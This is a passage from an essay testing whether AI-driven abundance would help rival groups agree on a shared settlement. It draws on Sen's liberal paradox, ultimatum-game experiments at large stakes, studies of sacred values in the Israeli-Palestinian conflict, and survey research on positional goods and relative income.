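where ">" means "ranks above". The ranking goes round in a circle, and whichever outcome we pick, another one ranks above it.

Sen's general result is that no rule that always picks out a best outcome can meet three conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule works whatever preferences people have, ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, and lets at least two people each decide between one pair of outcomes.

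The proof doesn't involve money, so making both men a thousand times richer leaves the circle intact as long as their rankings stay the same. More copies of the book wouldn't help either. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that both men can read the book. Prude will read it only if Lewd doesn't. He objects to Lewd's reading it, which is an external preference, and a second copy would just make it easier for Lewd to read the book.

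### Ways out of the paradox

One reply is to let the two men make a deal. Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, which both prefer to what happens if each decides for himself. Crooked Timber argues that this isn't illiberal, even if the result may be odd, because both men chose it and liberals defend the freedom to make contracts.

This reply suits the abundance argument well because it is a small case of moral trade. But the deal is hard to enforce. After signing, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it, so someone has to check that Prude reads it and that Lewd hasn't bought another copy. That could mean searching private homes, the sort of intrusion people want rights to prevent. If Prude becomes known for making such deals, Lewd might even start reading books that bore him so that Prude will offer him a deal to stop.

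Greater wealth can make these deals harder to reach. If Lewd's utility is logarithmic in wealth, the payment he would need to leave the book alone is a fixed fraction of his wealth, so Prude can still afford it when both are a thousand times richer. But suppose Lewd's utility levels off as *c*/(*c*+1), where *c* is his wealth, and reading the book is worth 0.01 to him. With one unit of wealth, he will give up the book for about 4% of it. Once he has 99 units, he won't give it up for any sum, because no amount of money could add as much as 0.01 to his utility. Satiable wants make people less likely to fight over resources, but also make their agreement on anything else harder to buy. Prude can still offer to read the book himself, which Lewd values for reasons other than money.

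Another way out is to define liberty more narrowly. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. On this view, liberalism doesn't apply to Lewd's reading because it makes Prude suffer. Sen (1971) replied that this version of liberalism was an "empty box". It would protect people's freedom only when nobody objected to what they did, so it would offer nothing to a minority or to someone who wanted privacy. A thin framework based on it would have the same weakness, since groups need protection mainly for things that others object to.

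In Sen's theorem, a right gives a person control over how society ranks two outcomes. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) objected to this and proposed treating rights in terms of a "game form", a description of which actions each person may take and what follows when everyone has acted. Lewd then has a right to open the book or leave it shut, and the outcome depends on what both men do. Rights of this kind can't contradict each other. Yet, as *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* acknowledges, people who all exercise their rights may still end up with an outcome that they all dislike. In this case Lewd reads the book, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it, and they can't get that outcome without a deal.

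Other researchers have found the paradox even where one might have hoped to escape it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* extends it to republican freedom, the philosopher Pettit's idea that a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung showed that the conflict can also arise when people understand the same events differently. For example, Prude sees Lewd reading pornography, while Lewd thinks he is reading a good novel. This result is more worrying for a pluralist settlement, since groups with opposed values often disagree about what is happening.

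We could also ignore external preferences and count only what each man wants for himself. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd reads it and the conflict disappears. Most liberals would probably say this about a novel.

Discarding external preferences is much less attractive as a general rule. Someone who wants to free slaves in another country has an external preference, and so does the planner who cares about farm animals. Annie and Bob's trade over recycling and litter also depends on external preferences. So an advocate of the abundance argument can't consistently count these preferences when they make a trade possible and discard them when they make a settlement harder.

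Besides, people still hold the preferences that a calculation leaves out. A philosopher may ignore Prude's feelings about Lewd when judging which outcome is best, but a negotiator who needs Prude's signature has to take them into account.

The most encouraging reply for a thin framework comes from *Constitutional and Liberal Rights (1996)*, which considers constitutional rights that every member of a community has agreed to. These rights can produce a similar paradox, but if the drafters chose well which actions to protect, conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur. Drafters might protect reading, for example, because most people care far more about what they read than about what their neighbours read.

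That may well be true today, but it might not be after a huge increase in wealth. Someone who has everything he wants for himself can become better off only through what happens to others. His external preferences, those about other people's lives, could then make up most of what he still wants, even if they had grown no stronger. People who write a constitution for citizens who worry about rent and illness might therefore underestimate how much their rich descendants would care how other people live.

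### Better off than what?

According to the abundance argument, nearly everyone will be better off, but that means little without a baseline to compare it with. If the law currently lets Lewd read, a ban would make him worse off, and if it forbids him to read, lifting the ban would make Prude worse off. Neither change is a Pareto improvement, so the Pareto test favours whichever law is already in place.

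The size of the gain depends on the baseline too. Suppose a believer has one unit of resources and lives in a country that forbids blasphemy. A pluralist settlement would give him 1,000 units but require him to tolerate blasphemy, which would lower his utility by 0.1. If his utility from *c* units of resources is *c*/(*c*+1), the extra resources would raise it by about 0.5, so the settlement would leave him about 0.4 better off than he is today.

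But suppose growth would bring him 100 units even if he refused. Signing then adds only 0.009, which is less than the 0.1 he still gives up, so he turns the offer down.

Whether he signs depends as much on his wants as on his fallback. If his wants are logarithmic, the step from 100 units to 1,000 is worth a third of the whole thousandfold gain. He would then sign even if blasphemy took away a fifth of the whole gain, which is roughly what it does in the example. The people whom abundance satisfies most easily may therefore have the least reason to compromise over values once they are rich.

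Whether claiming an unowned resource is a Pareto improvement depends on what the claim is compared with. A company that claims an asteroid can say that nobody is worse off than when the asteroid belonged to no one. But a rival might have claimed it a year later, or everyone might have agreed to own it jointly, and the rival would have been better off in either case. The definition of a Pareto improvement doesn't specify which comparison to use.

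### Refusing a gain

A party may accept that an offer makes it better off and still think the offer is unfair. Whether the party could reasonably refuse such an offer is close to a question Cohen raised about Rawls.

Cohen's *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* examines a defence of inequality that Rawls suggested and Brian Barry developed, and that even many egalitarians have found irresistible. Suppose everyone starts with 10 units, but talented people would produce much more if they could earn more. Allowing this would leave them with 30 units and everyone else with 14. Everyone would gain, so it seems perverse to object.

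Cohen answers that there is a third possibility. If the two groups are the same size, the same work could give everyone 22, which is also better for everyone than 10. The only obstacle is that the talented won't work as hard for 22 as for 30. Someone who complains about getting 14 is asking why the talented insist on 30, not asking to go back to 10.

The same reasoning applies when a leading AI power offers a small country a thousandth of the gains. The offer might make its people richer than ever, but they could still object if the leader could give them more and simply refused. The objection is weaker if a larger share would slow growth or put the settlement at risk. So the small country would want to know whether those harms are unavoidable or result only from the terms the leader has chosen.

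A country with a good objection to the leader's offer might still be unwise to refuse it. If the leader won't improve the offer, the country loses the money without resolving its complaint. People in laboratory experiments do sometimes turn down money because the split is unfair, though.

Hume would have resisted the idea that an equal split is the fair one. He granted that departing from equality robs the poor of more satisfaction than it adds to the rich, which is the idea of diminishing returns. But he thought that people's differing skill and industry would soon break up any equal division. Preventing this, he argued, would ruin the incentive to work and require constant inspection by officials with so much power that they would become tyrants. If machines did most of the work, his worry about incentives would lose much of its force, but his worry about the officials' power would remain.

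### Accepting an offer and endorsing the rules

Prude and Lewd both prefer that Prude, rather than Lewd, read the book, but they agree on nothing else. Prude wants to protect Lewd from it, and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. Sen (1996) later wrote in *Rights* that reflecting on the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". A unanimous vote for an outcome shows that everyone prefers it to the alternative on offer, but not that they accept each other's reasons or think the rules behind the vote are right.

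Rawls made a related distinction between a *modus vivendi*, a truce that both sides keep because it currently suits them, and principles that people with different beliefs all affirm as just. He wanted shared principles because a truce may fail as soon as the balance of power shifts. The abundance argument on its own supports only a truce, since it gives each party a reason to accept the terms but not to think them fair. A party may lose its reason to keep the truce once it has its gains, just as Maria will want to renegotiate once she is rich and secure.

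A defender of the argument could answer, with Hume, that endorsement isn't needed. Hume compares the rules of property to the understanding between two men rowing a boat. They have made each other no promises, but each keeps rowing because the other does and both want to move. Many useful rules probably work like this, and a pluralist settlement might hold for a long time among people who found each other's values repellent.

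Hume's account of how such rules arise supports Drexler's argument less well. Hume says that they develop gradually, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that comes from breaking them. Drexler's argument works best when the parties face the whole expansion as a single decision, but in that case nobody can learn from small breaches before the stakes are highest.

Hume's rowers also need each other, but some parties to a settlement may not be needed by anyone. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only with our permission. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians this way, and had then thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

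Many philosophers would reject the idea that being weak removes a person's claim to justice, but it is hard to dismiss as a prediction of how powerful people will act. If machines can do all the work and all the fighting, most of humanity could be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. If the few who controlled the machines chose to share, everyone else could live very well and have good reason to agree to the arrangement, but it would go ahead whether or not they agreed.

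## What experiments show about large stakes and sacred values

Hume's weak creatures would have to take whatever the strong gave them, but most parties to a settlement could at least refuse an offer. Economists use a simple experiment to study when people refuse offers.

In the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues first studied in 1982, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. Each gets the suggested share if the responder accepts, but both get nothing if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would keep nearly everything.

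In practice, proposers in industrialised societies offer 40–50% of the total on average, and responders tend to see anything below 20–30% as unfair, according to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). Many responders will give up money to punish a proposer who offers so little. The abundance argument holds only if they do this much less often when the total is enormous.

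### A year's income for one decision

Many people would refuse 1% of $10, but probably few would refuse 1% of $10 million. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this intuition in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), working in villages in northeast India, where a research budget could pay for very large stakes. According to *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016), 458 people in eight villages each played once, for totals between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The largest total was worth about 1,600 hours' pay.

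Proposers hardly ever make very low offers unprompted, so the instructions explained why a responder might accept one. Of the offers made, 88% were below 30% of the total, and a fifth were below 10%. Proposers offered smaller shares when the total was larger, but responders still refused less often, as these figures from one version of the experiment show.

| Total in rupees | Hours of pay | Offers refused |
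|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 46% |
| 200 | 16 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 0% |

A responder who turned down a tenth of the smallest total lost about ten minutes' pay. Turning down a tenth of the largest total would have cost her 160 hours' pay, and nobody in this version did so. This is good evidence for the weak version of the abundance argument.

The strong version needs nearly everyone to accept. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that, across the whole experiment, one responder in 24 refused at the top stake and more than a quarter refused at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income. With only 24 games at the top stake, the true refusal rate there could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21%.

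Even a low refusal rate could be too high for a settlement that needs every major power to agree. If ten governments each had a 1 in 24 chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that at least one refused would be about 35%. If each had a 1 in 4 chance of refusing, it would be about 94%.

Responders also refused fewer low offers at higher stakes in other experiments with real money. In a Slovak study by Slonim and Roth, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan also cover, people played ten rounds for totals worth between 2.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Responders refused 26% of offers below half at the lowest stake and 14% at the highest. The fall only appeared once players had some experience, which weakens the case for applying the result to a single enormous decision.

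### Refusing is cheaper for the rich

The Indian villagers accepted poor offers because refusing would have meant giving up so much money. But a given sum matters less to a responder who already has more. Karagözoğlu and Urhan credit the economist Richard Thaler with suggesting that the smallest offer a person will accept grows with her wealth. On this view, people reject more unfair offers as they get richer.

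A month's income in those villages was about $41. Someone a thousand times richer could give that up in protest and hardly notice. So the experiment supports Drexler's argument best if poor parties decide on the whole expansion before any of it arrives. After several years of growth, a government may be rich enough to reject the next instalment because its rival is getting more.

People's predictions suggest that very large sums wouldn't entirely remove their objection to unfairness. Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the smallest share they would accept. The average answer was 20% for totals of $10 to $100 and 10.5% for an imaginary $1 million. Taken literally, the second average means turning down $100,000 so that a stranger couldn't have $900,000. I doubt most of them would do that if the money were real, and a few people who insisted on half could have raised the average substantially.

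### What the other side offers

In the ultimatum game, proposers offer about the same share, on average, whether the total is small or large. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 comparisons between small and large stakes, with 3,233 participants in all, and excluded studies that used imaginary money. The average difference in the share offered in the ultimatum game was 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much offers vary from person to person. Offers did fall in India, but the instructions there had encouraged low offers.

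Proposers may keep their offers high when the total is large because they have more to lose from a refusal. Larney and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share when the total was larger, by 0.14 standard deviations, and the difference was bigger in studies that raised the stakes more. Extending their fitted line to a thousandfold increase gives a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations, although no dictator experiment in the set went beyond a hundredfold.

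For anyone who would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines, the experiments give no reason to expect that a richer dictator would share a larger fraction, and some reason to expect a smaller one.

### Poker players with a share of the pot

In the ultimatum game, if one player refuses the other's offer, both get nothing. The amount at stake matters much less when the loser keeps a share, as in one version of Drexler's model.

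Online poker comes closer to that case. Goldreich and Pomorski (summarised by Karagözoğlu and Urhan) studied 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of around $80,000 and a maximum of more than $1 million. Once nine or fewer players remained, any of them could propose dividing the money instead of playing on. A player who turned down the deal kept her chips and her chance of winning, so her fallback was worth more when the prize pool was larger.

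Players reached a deal in 31% of the tournaments. In another 34%, someone proposed a deal but the talks failed. A larger prize pool had a tiny effect on whether players proposed or agreed to a deal, and no significant effect among tournaments with pools under $100,000.

Poker players probably enjoy risk more than most people, and the tournaments with the biggest prizes may attract the richest players. Still, the contrast with the Indian villages matches the model's prediction that larger stakes make people accept poor terms when refusal would leave them with nothing, but have little effect when refusal leaves them a chance at the whole prize.

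None of these players had to give up anything they cared about to get the money. A responder who accepts 10% of a stranger's cash doesn't have to let blasphemers into her town or hand over a shrine. To test whether people would make that kind of concession for money, experimenters have to ask about things people say they won't sell.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes two kinds of choice involving sacred values. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as money. If a hospital director lets a child die to save $1 million, most people will be appalled, and they may think badly of her just for taking a long time to decide. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. If the director has one donor liver and two dying children, people will pity her and won't blame her for choosing.

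The same decision can sometimes fit either description. If the director explains that $1 million will pay for operations on ten other children, she is weighing lives against lives, and people who were ready to condemn her may change their minds.

Some researchers conclude that most sacred values are only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) explain in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that participants in laboratory experiments have modified their supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily. A more general argument for the sceptical view is that nobody can devote all her time, money and energy to one value, so everyone makes trade-offs in practice. If the sceptical view is right, a large enough gain, tactfully presented, should win over nearly anyone.

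But those laboratory participants were mainly North American students judging unrealistic scenarios. A student who compromises over an imaginary hospital may have had little commitment to begin with. Ginges and colleagues therefore studied people whose own homes and land were in dispute.

### Peace deals with and without money

They surveyed three groups living in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or with its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

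All the participants opposed the proposed compromises, but some opposed them absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Among the students, 54% took the same position on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes. About four in five of the refugee participants took this position on the right of return.

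Ginges and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of three kinds of hypothetical two-state peace deal. A third saw only a compromise over something sacred, which the researchers called the taboo deal. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest saw a version in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred. These are three of the six sets of deals.

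| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
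| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

As an economist would expect, adding a material benefit to the deal made people who opposed the compromise without being absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violence against it. But the added benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, and this happened among settlers, students and refugees.

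The benefits included more than cash. One deal promised settlers that Israelis would be able to live "in peace and prosperity", free of the threat of war, and another promised refugees much the same. These deals offered a small-scale version of what Drexler hopes will bring rivals together, and they made matters worse among absolutists.

But the sums were small by the standards of the abundance argument. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to around $140 per person. A thousandfold expansion might have a different effect, because no one has ever had to turn down an offer that large. The deals were also hypothetical. Participants only reported their feelings or predicted how far their own side would support violence.

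### Whether a bigger offer would work

A little evidence suggests that larger payments can be less acceptable than smaller ones. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) describe asking the families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and 1 million less acceptable still. A small payment could make up for a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large one implied that the bomber had died for money.

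The Lakota Sioux, many of whom are poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the United States government has claimed since 1877. They say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. The villagers in India accepted a small share of a year's income, but nobody had asked them to sell something tied to their identity.

Absolutists can matter even when they are few. In a review of this research, Ginges and Atran write that sacred causes usually move only a small segment of a population to violence. But Hamas won 57% of the seats in the 2006 Palestinian election with 44% of the vote, against 41% for its main rival. A public offer of money reaches everyone at once, so it may make one half of the electorate more willing to compromise while increasing the other half's opposition enough to bring down the government that accepted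 it.

Later work supports the finding but doesn't settle how general it is. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as reporting that material offers can also backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability. That value had no religious basis at first, which suggests that people can come to treat new things as sacred. Abundance might therefore satisfy old demands while new, equally absolute ones replace them.

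*What Sustains Wars*, a more recent account of the same research programme, says that buying off committed fighters "could well backfire", but also acknowledges that calculation plays a large part in struggles over power and resources. The backfire results all come from Atran, Ginges and their collaborators, so replication by an independent team would be very useful. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence*, a study of young Israeli Jews, reports that support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with practical benefits. This finding fits the pattern, but the study concerns motives for violence rather than offers of money.

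### Prosperity with no strings attached

A defender of the abundance argument could say that Ginges and colleagues tested the effect of offering a bribe, but that abundance needn't depend on concessions. If AI made everyone rich whatever they signed, nobody would be asking the settlers to sell the land. The parties could share out the gains first and discuss Jerusalem separately.

Absolutists will see prosperity that is conditional on a compromise as payment for betrayal. Offering it unconditionally would avoid that insult, but it would also remove their material reason to compromise. The believer who was asked to tolerate blasphemy signed when refusing meant staying poor, but refused when he would be fairly rich anyway. I can't see how one offer could both avoid the insult and keep the incentive, though an unconditional gift might improve relations enough to help later.

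Gifts don't always improve relations. After the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, some villagers told Atran and Axelrod that the United States was trying to buy their support, pointing to the American helicopters and the aid agency signs everywhere. They praised the Cuban doctors, who had treated patients in remote villages and left without making speeches. In Indonesia, however, American help after the December 2004 tsunami greatly improved people's opinion of the United States. A country or company that hands out the proceeds of AI could get either reaction, depending on what people think it wants in return.

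### Concessions that cost no money

Symbolic concessions worked better than money. When the deal required the other side to give up something sacred too, absolutists in all three groups were less angry. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter, which would reduce such support from half of a group to a fifth. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half.

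The concession didn't make participants more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state, so they probably didn't see it as a sign that the other side would keep its word. It's less clear that the concession was purely symbolic. A settler who hears that Palestinians have renounced the right of return may expect fewer demands in ten years, which has practical value even if the deal has Israel admit no refugees.

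Leaders also seemed to care about such gestures. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", and that they could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. He also pointed out that the Hamas government had let its employees go unpaid rather than say that Israel had this right.

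Each man wanted the other side to go first. Symbolic concessions are also hard for the side that has to make them. Israeli recognition of the right of return was one of the concessions that calmed the refugees, but settlers saw that recognition as a taboo deal in itself. A package of mutual recognition might work because each side would see the other giving something up, but economic growth doesn't make it easier to apologise.

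Some people may reject any such exchange. Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel. The experiments also measured outrage and support for violence rather than whether anyone would sign an agreement, so they don't show that a concession that reduces anger would produce consent.

### Changing what the value requires

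A sacred value can also leave more room for compromise than its defenders first suggest. Atran and Axelrod recommend looking for ambiguity in what it covers, dropping outdated claims, or giving another sacred value priority for a time. For example, someone who will never give up Jerusalem may not have a fixed view of Jerusalem's boundaries. Negotiators could then divide the districts between two governments, and both could say they had kept the city.

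Their best historical case is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who went to Jerusalem to address the Israeli parliament. Sadat wrote in his memoir that Egyptians had been used to regarding Israel as "taboo". He said that the 1973 war had restored Egypt's pride, and he came to see his peace mission as sacred in its own right. In Tetlock's terms, he had turned a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. Politicians tend to present their motives favorably in memoirs, and Egypt also had material reasons for peace, but the case at least shows a leader presenting compromise as a duty.

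This kind of reframing works best when the value is broad, because it is much harder to find ambiguity in a commitment to a particular building on a particular site.

### One site and two faiths

Suppose two groups hold the same shrine sacred and neither will accept a copy, however good, so there can only ever be one. If abundance can't settle their dispute, a thin framework needs some other rule for it.

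Powell's case for drawing lots instead of fighting depends on both groups counting what they would lose in a war. Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of taking the shrine by force, while B thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping it. If each also expects the war to destroy wealth equal to a tenth of the shrine's value, A will accept a 50% chance in a lottery and B a 40% chance, so they can easily agree on odds. But an absolutist won't subtract lost money from the value of a shrine. If both groups are absolutists, A demands a 60% chance and B demands 50%, which no lottery can provide because the two add up to more than 100%.

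The prospect of avoiding deaths might persuade people whom money doesn't. If both groups hold the lives of their young people sacred, a lottery that spares them is a tragic trade-off, one between two sacred values, and has a better chance of being accepted. Religion can help as well. In the Book of Joshua, the Israelites divide Canaan among their tribes by lot, and believers could accept a result that they attributed to God. But the tribes shared a God, and two rival faiths might not agree on who had decided the draw. A lottery also wouldn't restrain people who would fight whatever their chances of success. Ginges and colleagues didn't include a lottery among their deals, so we can only guess how absolutists would react to one.

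The groups could share the building by taking turns or dividing it between them. This suits people who mainly want to pray there. The student deals asked Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Sovereignty is separate from access, so an agreement could guarantee access while leaving sovereignty vague. Both groups would also give up exclusive control, so each could see the other making a sacrifice. Abundance could help by paying for guards, separate entrances and repairs.

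Sharing a place fails if one group believes the other's presence defiles it, because that group's objection is then an external preference. It also fails if the two faiths need different buildings on the same spot, as with the Temple and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, because each turn would require demolishing the other faith's building.

**Leaving the site with those who hold it sacred.** If only one group holds the site sacred, this is the easiest solution, and abundance makes it easier still. The other group may want the land for housing or defence, and can take compensation instead, since the non-absolutists in the experiments did respond to material benefits. The believers can then keep the shrine without anyone offering them money for it. Nardo's plan to reserve nearby resources for ordinary values relies on the same kind of difference in what people value.

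The rule rewards people for declaring things sacred. Anyone can say in a survey that no benefit would be great enough, and politicians already exploit sacred values for votes. A group that expected to lose a valuable harbour in negotiations would have a reason to claim that a saint had landed there. Asking for proof that is hard to fake, such as a long record of pilgrimage, would keep out some false claims, but it would also favour old religions over new ones and groups with access to the site over groups that had lost it.

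When both groups sincerely hold the shrine sacred, the rule doesn't settle the dispute, and whoever controls the site will probably keep it. In the experiments, refugees reacted less angrily to a deal without a return to Israel if Israel acknowledged that their claim was historically legitimate. The group that keeps the shrine might likewise make the outcome more bearable for the other group by acknowledging its claim and guaranteeing it the right to visit. It would have to do so sincerely, and before anyone mentioned compensation.

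## What surveys show about relative position

Two religious groups can fight over a shrine because neither will accept a copy. People who want to rank first have a similar problem, since a second first prize would make the original worth less.

Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods" in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His definition, as quoted in *Note Biografiche*, a memoir of Hirsch with essays by two of his sons, covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or get worse as more people use them. Hirsch contrasted them with material goods, which an economy can keep producing more of. The book's publisher, Routledge, gives flushing toilets as an example of a material good and a Rembrandt as an example of a positional one.

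Growth can relieve some of the crowding. For instance, a city that can dig tunnels cheaply can add road space. But as the encyclopedia entry *positional economy* points out, not everyone can be president of the company, however productive an economy becomes.

Many goods are partly positional. A nursing degree teaches skills that help patients, but it also helps the graduate beat other applicants. Hirsch's son Donald argues in *Note Biografiche* that a better-educated workforce can make everyone more prosperous, but that employers also use qualifications to filter candidates, so people end up overqualified. The title of Shaharit's 2016 review of Hirsch's book, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better*, describes the result.

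### Ten people and ten places

The economist John Maynard Keynes had drawn a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. By then, he thought, people might have met their absolute needs, which they feel regardless of what others have. But people also have relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them puts them above others. Keynes thought these might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

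Suppose ten people own 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units. If everything grows a thousandfold, the poorest has 10,000 units, a hundred times what the richest used to have, but she is still tenth. If she moves up to third, the seven people who were third to ninth each drop a place, and the average place is still 5.5, as it is at any level of wealth.

Being above average is a less demanding aim. Nine of the ten could achieve it if they had 11 units each and the tenth had 1, but the tenth has little reason to agree to that.

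### More money, or more than others

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to measure how much people care about relative position (*Is More Always Better?*, 1998). They asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000, so you can buy twice as much as in the first but earn half as much as everyone else.

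According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of respondents rejected greater wealth for all if it meant a fall in their own standing. The answers depended heavily on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that summarises several of these surveys, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the goods for which relative position mattered most, and that it mattered least for vacation time. This fits the argument that abundance would make agreement easier, since free time is among the things automation should supply most easily.

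But a person might choose the smaller income because she hates being behind, not because she wants to be ahead. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, added a third option to separate the two motives. In one version of her income question, respondents could earn $2,000 a month while others averaged $2,300, earn $1,700 while others averaged $1,400, or earn $1,700 like everyone else. Her respondents were 1,119 Americans, half of whom chose for an imaginary grandchild.

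| | Most in absolute terms | More than others | Same as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| House size | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Vacation days | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Apartment size | 47% | 22% | 31% |

Two-thirds of respondents turned down the highest income, choosing instead to have the same as everyone else (25%) or to be ahead of the average (43%). An equal settlement would suit the first group, but no settlement can put everybody ahead of the average. The remaining 32% wanted the most money and would accept an unequal settlement if it paid them more.

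### What happens when the sums get bigger

In a later study, from 2005, Solnick and Hemenway asked the income question at two levels. When the choice was between $50,000 and $100,000, 33% of respondents chose the lower income, which put them ahead of others. When it was between $200,000 and $400,000, 48% did.

This would weaken the abundance argument, because it suggests that people care more about rank as they get richer. Mageli gives the plausible reason that losing some money hurts less the richer you are, and the same reasoning applies to refusing unfair offers. Diminishing returns are supposed to make people content with a smaller share, but they also make it easier to give up wealth for status.

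Mageli's own results are weaker. The share of respondents who chose to be ahead on income rose from 40% to 45% as the amounts rose fourfold, a difference that could be due to chance. After she adjusted for respondents' circumstances, the difference was about nine percentage points and barely statistically significant. For test scores, higher levels made respondents less likely to choose to be ahead.

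We can also infer little about a thousandfold increase from a fourfold one. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points with every doubling, it would reach 67% after a thousandfold increase based on Mageli's unadjusted figures, and exceed 100% based on Solnick and Hemenway's.

There is also a theoretical objection. Hirsch expected status to account for a growing part of what people get from consumption. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, argues that this needn't make people in richer societies seek status more, because status may also become more expensive. If all your neighbours can afford a bigger house, you need a much bigger one to stand out, and you may decide not to bother.

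### How far to trust the answers

None of these respondents had to give up any money, and they may have doubted that prices would stay the same. If everyone else earned twice as much as you, they would probably outbid you for a house near a good school, so you might choose to be ahead just to avoid losing the house. Some of what looks like envy of other people's income may also be envy of their free time. *What motivates positional concerns for income?* reports that people were more likely to follow others when the question could also be about leisure.

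People may also hide what they want. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran experiments with 4,934 Americans that varied a person's income, the average income in the country and what others believed the person earned. When respondents stated their own preferences, they preferred on average that others think them poorer. The researchers asked a different group to predict what most people would choose and paid a bonus for correct predictions. Their predictions implied that people wanted to look richer.

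In the paid version, the average respondent would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income by 1%, and 0.259% to have others think their income is 1% higher. Bottan and colleagues estimate that the private satisfaction of being richer than others matters at most 19.3% as much as having others see that one is richer.

The bonus may have made people more honest, but it also meant asking them to predict what others would choose instead of what they would choose themselves. Bottan and colleagues assume that people base these predictions on their own preferences. Yet they also cite research in which most people said they cared much less about status than others do. If the respondents here believed the same, the paid version probably exaggerates how much people care about status.

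Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. Some would pay to make their peers richer, perhaps because richer neighbours fund better public services. When asked about school grades instead of income, respondents on average wanted their peers to do well.

Studies of actual behaviour support the view that people care about relative position, though it isn't always clear why. Participants in an experiment by Obst (2025) gave up leisure for a higher relative income. The effect didn't depend on how visible a good was, and it appeared for education, health and private pensions. Some participants may have wanted security, which abundance could provide. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes who earn less than average play worse the further their pay falls below it. *Positional spending and status seeking in rural China*, by Brown, Bulte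 and Zhang, found that households in 26 villages in a remote part of China spent more on things others could see when their neighbours did, but this could be imitation rather than rivalry.

Concern about relative position doesn't seem to be limited to rich Western countries. When Carlsson and Qin (2008) surveyed households in rural China, they knew of only one earlier study of Chinese respondents, which had found very small differences between Chinese and American students. However, students in the two countries may be more alike than the general populations are.

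### Adding rank to the bargain

Someone who chooses the smaller income in a survey might still accept a future in which others become far richer than she does. To see why, suppose her utility is

ln(own wealth) − *b* × ln(others' wealth),

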